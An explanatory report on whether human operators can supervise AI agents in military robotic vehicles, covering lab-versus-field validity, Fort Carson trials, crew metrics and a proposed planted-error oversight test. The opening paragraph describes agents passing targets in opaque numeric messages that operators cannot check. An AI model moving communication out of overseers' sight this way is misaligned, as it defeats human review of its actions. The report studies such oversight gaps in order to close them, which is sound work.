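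Agents may also exchange information in forms that people can't read, such as long lists of numbers from inside a neural network. This could be faster than sentences and lose less detail. But if one agent passes a target to another this way, the operator can't check what it passed on, and a software-written summary may leave out the part that mattered. Designers could allow such messages for routine work, such as combining sensor data, and require any order that changes a vehicle's task to use the structured format. The receiving agent would then have to act only on the readable order, since otherwise the operator would be checking a message that had no effect on the vehicle's actions.

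## Whether laboratory results hold for soldiers in the field

Most of the operators in these experiments were students or other civilians. They worked in simulations, with agents whose mistakes the researchers had planned. Holder and colleagues write that one reason AI and robotics projects fail is that systems are hard to move from the laboratory to "messy real-world environments." Experimental results can also fail to carry over, and whether they overstate or understate an effect depends on how the experiment differed from combat.

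| Feature of the experiments | How it could distort the results |
|---|---|
| Students took part instead of soldiers | Too much misuse if military training makes people more careful, too little if it teaches them to trust the system |
| Researchers scripted the agent's mistakes and explanations | Explanations look too helpful, because participants had the information they needed to find the mistakes |
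| Missions lasted about half an hour | Operators catch too many mistakes because they don't get exhausted, or too few because they have no time to learn the agent's habits |
| The agent made frequent mistakes, at a rate the researchers set | Operators catch too many mistakes, because they soon learn to expect them |
| No enemy tried to deceive anyone | Operators catch too many mistakes, because they can rely on the information they check against |
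| Nobody could die | Unclear, because danger could make people more careful or less able to think |

The agent's error rate may matter most. In the first convoy experiment, a third of the detours the agent proposed were bad. Operators who saw a short reason rejected 81% of the bad detours and 9% of the good ones, so about four in five of their rejections were right. If the agent were wrong only once in 100 proposals and operators rejected detours at the same rates, then out of 1,000 proposals they would reject about 8 of the 10 bad ones and 89 of the 990 good ones. Only 8% of their rejections would be right, and operators who find that their objections are nearly always mistaken will probably stop objecting.

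Long shifts could make this worse. Watching several screens for hours is tiring, and a crew may start to miss the agent's updates.

Convoy operators also caught bad detours by reading messages from command, which were always reliable. An enemy who forged or delayed such messages could mislead the agent and also deprive the operator of this way to catch its mistakes. Brandon Perelman, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, says in the laboratory's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020) that war also worsens the problems of rough terrain and obscured sensors.

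Comparisons between displays may carry over to the field better than the scores themselves. In the first convoy experiment, a short reason cut misuse from 54% to 19%, and it could still help soldiers even if both figures were quite different in the field. But the simulation paused while operators decided, so a display that takes longer to read could lose its advantage when the vehicles keep moving.

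### What soldiers did at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired live ammunition at targets from armed robotic vehicles. Four crews controlled the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles, with one soldier in each crew responsible for driving and another for the gun. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to spot and hit its targets.

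The soldiers did not trust the vehicles much. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 and the gunners rated it at 3.50. Despite substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand.

Convoy operators in the laboratory had to accept or reject each proposal, whereas the soldiers at Fort Carson could often avoid using the autonomy. Experiments that make people work with an agent can't measure such disuse. The soldiers' disuse may have been sensible, since the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and could only drive slowly in autonomous mode. The gunnery scores are also weak evidence for the autonomy, because the crews did so much of the work themselves.

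The gunners also had a low opinion of the self-driving functions, which they hadn't used. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the drivers had influenced them. An experiment with one participant at a time would miss this effect. A single sceptical crew member could change how a whole crew uses an agent.

### The Army's 25% target

The Army Research Laboratory's Human-Autonomy Teaming programme aimed to raise a crew's comprehension of uncrewed vehicles by 25% by the end of the 2019 fiscal year. Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, define what the crew had to comprehend:

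- **Actions:** what the vehicle is doing now, its status and its location.
- **Intentions:** the sequence of actions it needs to reach its goals.
- **Goals:** the state that the crew wants to reach, through the autonomy or by its own control.
- **General reasoning:** the algorithms, rules of thumb and prior information the vehicle uses, and their limits.

To test crews that control two robotic vehicles from inside a crewed one, the laboratory built 14 mock crew stations. The stations ran the same interface software as the Army's prototypes, with simulated vehicles and terrain.

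The first two displays had a much simpler test, in which ten civilian employees of the laboratory tried them at desktop computers. Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020) describe this test in a companion note of the same name.

One new display showed a robotic vehicle's full planned route, while the existing interface only drew a line from start to destination. Participants drew the route they expected the vehicle to take. With the new display, they only had to copy the exact route they had been shown. The area between the drawn route and the real one was 83% smaller on average with the new display, which the researchers report as a 319% improvement. They accept that any remaining error was in the drawing. Seeing the route in advance is useful to a crew, but the test doesn't show that the crew would know what the vehicle will do when it meets a crater that isn't on its map.

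The other display compared a route with the shortest one on ease of movement, radio signal and distance from possible bombs. Participants looked at a route on a map and chose what the vehicle had taken into account: ease of movement, jammers, bombs or all the threats. Their performance improved by 15.89% on average with the display, which is below the target. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because everyone completed 44 maps without the display and then the same 44 with it.

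The route display therefore beat the target on a test that revealed the answer, and the comparison display missed it on a harder test. Neither test used soldiers or a crew working together. Active-duty soldiers later tried the programme's software in the mock crew stations, and the laboratory passed the more mature designs to engineers for trials in vehicles. The Army Research Laboratory article reporting this gives no scores, so it's unclear whether a crew of soldiers ever reached 25%.

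Even full marks on both tests would not have shown whether the crew could supervise the vehicle, because a participant could get them without judging whether a route was a good idea.

### Measuring a whole crew

In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), from Arizona State University and the Army laboratory, proposed ways to measure how well a crew works with its robotic vehicles. They had no working vehicle or experienced crew to study, so they drew on earlier research and interviews with two Army majors. They stress that their measures still need testing.

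To measure communication, Huang and colleagues suggest counting how often crew members "push" information before anyone asks for it and how often others have to "pull" it by asking. For example, a drone operator who sees a tank approaching from behind should push that warning at once. The researchers expect more well-timed pushing in crews whose members trust one another. They would also record who talks to whom. If every message goes through the commander, the commander can become a bottleneck just when the crew is busiest.

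These counts are hard to interpret, because a quiet crew may be well practised or may have lost track of the situation. The words a crew uses may give another clue. In transcripts of four gunnery runs from Fort Carson, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6–8% of what crews said, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. Four runs are too few to show that such words indicate good teamwork.

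Testers can measure coordination by inserting a "roadblock", an unexpected problem that the crew has to solve together. For example, the gunner's video might fail just as the software detects a target. The gunner has to tell the others, and the driver or commander has to confirm the target with another sensor. The testers record who noticed the problem, whom they told and what the crew did. This record shows whether information reached the person who needed it, which individual questionnaires would not.

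For recovery, Huang and colleagues cite a formula:

recovery score = (time of the fix − time the crew recognises the problem) / length of the event × 100

Suppose a failure causes trouble for 10 minutes. One crew recognises it after 2 minutes and fixes it after 5, for a score of 30. Another recognises it after 8 minutes and fixes it after 9, for a score of 10. A lower score is meant to be better, so the crew that took 4 minutes longer to fix the problem gets the better score. (An example with invented data in the same report contradicts the text by treating higher scores as better.) Testers should start the clock when the failure begins and separately report how long the crew took to notice it.

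Armies also replace crew members all the time, so results from teams that never change could overstate or understate how well military crews perform. Huang and colleagues describe experiments with simulated drones in which teams whose members changed did worse at first, but later coped better with disruptions than teams that had stayed together.

### Research needs that remain

In a review of the Army laboratory's work, the National Academies list key problems its researchers were exploring, including trust, people's mental models of space, how to estimate how well a team will do, and agents that understand and adapt to people. The National Academies also argue that researchers need to study people and technology both separately and together.

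Researchers have made progress on most of these problems but have solved none of them for combat. Adaptive software still lacks a trigger fast and reliable enough for a fight. The Army's infantry robot sometimes made wrong inferences about its squad, and the evidence on West Point cadets' trust in AI comes only from a short identification task.

Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024) still call trust and explainability significant challenges in their survey of tactical human-machine teams, *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*. Even the basic question of what to display remained open. University and Army researchers studied it from 2023 to August 2025, again in simulation, in a project described in the Automotive Research Center's *Investigating Required Transparency Information and Display Features through an Empirical Study*.

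### A test of oversight

The most direct way to find out whether operators can supervise an agent is to deliberately make it fail and see what they do. The roadblocks that Huang and colleagues describe are a good model for such a test.

1. Trained crews from the units that will use the agent practise with it until it is familiar.
2. Testers plant errors in the information the agent receives, such as an outdated map or a false sensor report. The agent's plan and its explanation will then both be wrong, as they could be in a real failure.
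3. The errors vary. The agent's own explanation gives some away, while others show up only in another source. In some cases the agent fails to raise an alarm. An opposing team causes further errors with decoys and jamming.
4. The errors are rare and spread over several days, and the crews don't know when to expect them.
5. Safety staff who know about every error can stop the vehicles, and nobody uses live ammunition.
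6. Testers replay the same events in a simulation with the agent acting alone, to estimate the harm it would have done without an operator.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which testers have made 20 wrong, and that the 20 errors would have caused 50 simulated deaths. Comparable crews try two displays, with these invented results:

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors detected, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
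| Median time from proposal to intervention | 40 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Simulated deaths prevented, out of 50 | 18 | 30 |
| Correct proposals rejected, out of 980 | 49 | 196 |

Crews with display A notice more errors but often intervene too late. Crews with display B prevent more deaths, but they reject 20% of the agent's good advice, compared with 5% for display A. The higher rejection rate may be acceptable if the advice was about detours, but rejecting good advice about shooting down missiles could lead to more deaths than the interventions prevent. Testers would have to subtract those deaths from the number prevented.

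A test with 20 errors can reveal a very bad display but is too small to justify approving a good one. Even if crews caught all 20, their true miss rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Crews would have to catch about 300 errors in a row to show that the rate was below about 1%. Armies could collect that many across several units, but the analysis would have to group the results by crew because crews differ.

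Soldiers who know they are being tested will also look harder for mistakes than they would on an ordinary night. Planting occasional errors in routine training, long after the agent enters service, would reduce this problem and show whether crews become less careful over time.

A record of approvals cannot replace such a test. If an operator approved all 1,000 of an agent's proposals, the log would look the same whether the agent was right every time or was wrong 20 times and the operator missed every error. Response times help a little, since nobody can check a proposed air strike in one second, but an operator who took ten seconds may have been talking on the radio for most of that time.

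Rejections are even harder to judge from a log than approvals. Investigators may eventually learn whether an approved strike had the right target, but they may never find out whether the operator was right to reject a strike, because it never happened. Logs of what the operator saw and when are still valuable for investigating an accident, but they can't show how many accidents the operator would prevent.

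### Fielding and testing

The Pentagon is moving much faster than this research. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that a 30 November memo gave officials until 4 December to issue guidance on robotics careers, until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to nominate a commander. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't provide it.

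Vincent's article gives no deadline for testing how well operators supervise agents. The command could still require such tests, and its planned start on 1 October 2027 is not a date for fielding any particular agent. But its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces, so it will probably face pressure to put quantity first.

There is a serious military case for fielding these systems quickly. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army won at Agincourt in 1415. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than you do. If the enemy fires a $100,000 missile at a $1,000 drone, the drone's owner loses less money even when the missile hits. An army that waits for perfect evidence could meet an enemy that already has thousands of these drones. Delay can also lead to deaths on its own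 side, because soldiers keep doing dangerous jobs that a robot could have done. And some faults appear only when soldiers use the equipment, as the technical problems at Fort Carson did.

Field experiments have also produced some encouraging results. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that in an Army experiment with robotic vehicles, the software that shows crews their own location and the robots' locations mostly worked well. General Coffman of the US Army called one target recognition system "a leap-ahead" capability, but he said that not all of the technology had succeeded. His overall impression is useful for deciding what to develop next, but it doesn't show how often crews caught the recognition system's mistakes.

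The argument for testing first is based on the harm a fault can do once the equipment is in use. Years before Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, Army tests had shown that it could misclassify aircraft. A software fault can also affect every unit at once, whereas one badly trained crew endangers only the people near it. Some decisions, such as cutting crews, are also hard to reverse. Perelman expected better automation to let the Army cut crews from three or four people per vehicle to two, although researchers said in 2020 that the technology wasn't ready. If the Army makes those cuts and the agent then proves unreliable, the remaining crew may not have time to check it.

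A test exercise of a week or two would fit easily into the ten months between the memo and the command's planned start. It is harder to agree on what to do if crews miss half of the planted errors and a better interface would take another year. A commander could reasonably field an unarmed scout anyway and improve it in use. The year's delay would be easier to justify for an agent that proposes targets, because an error the crew misses could get the wrong people killed.
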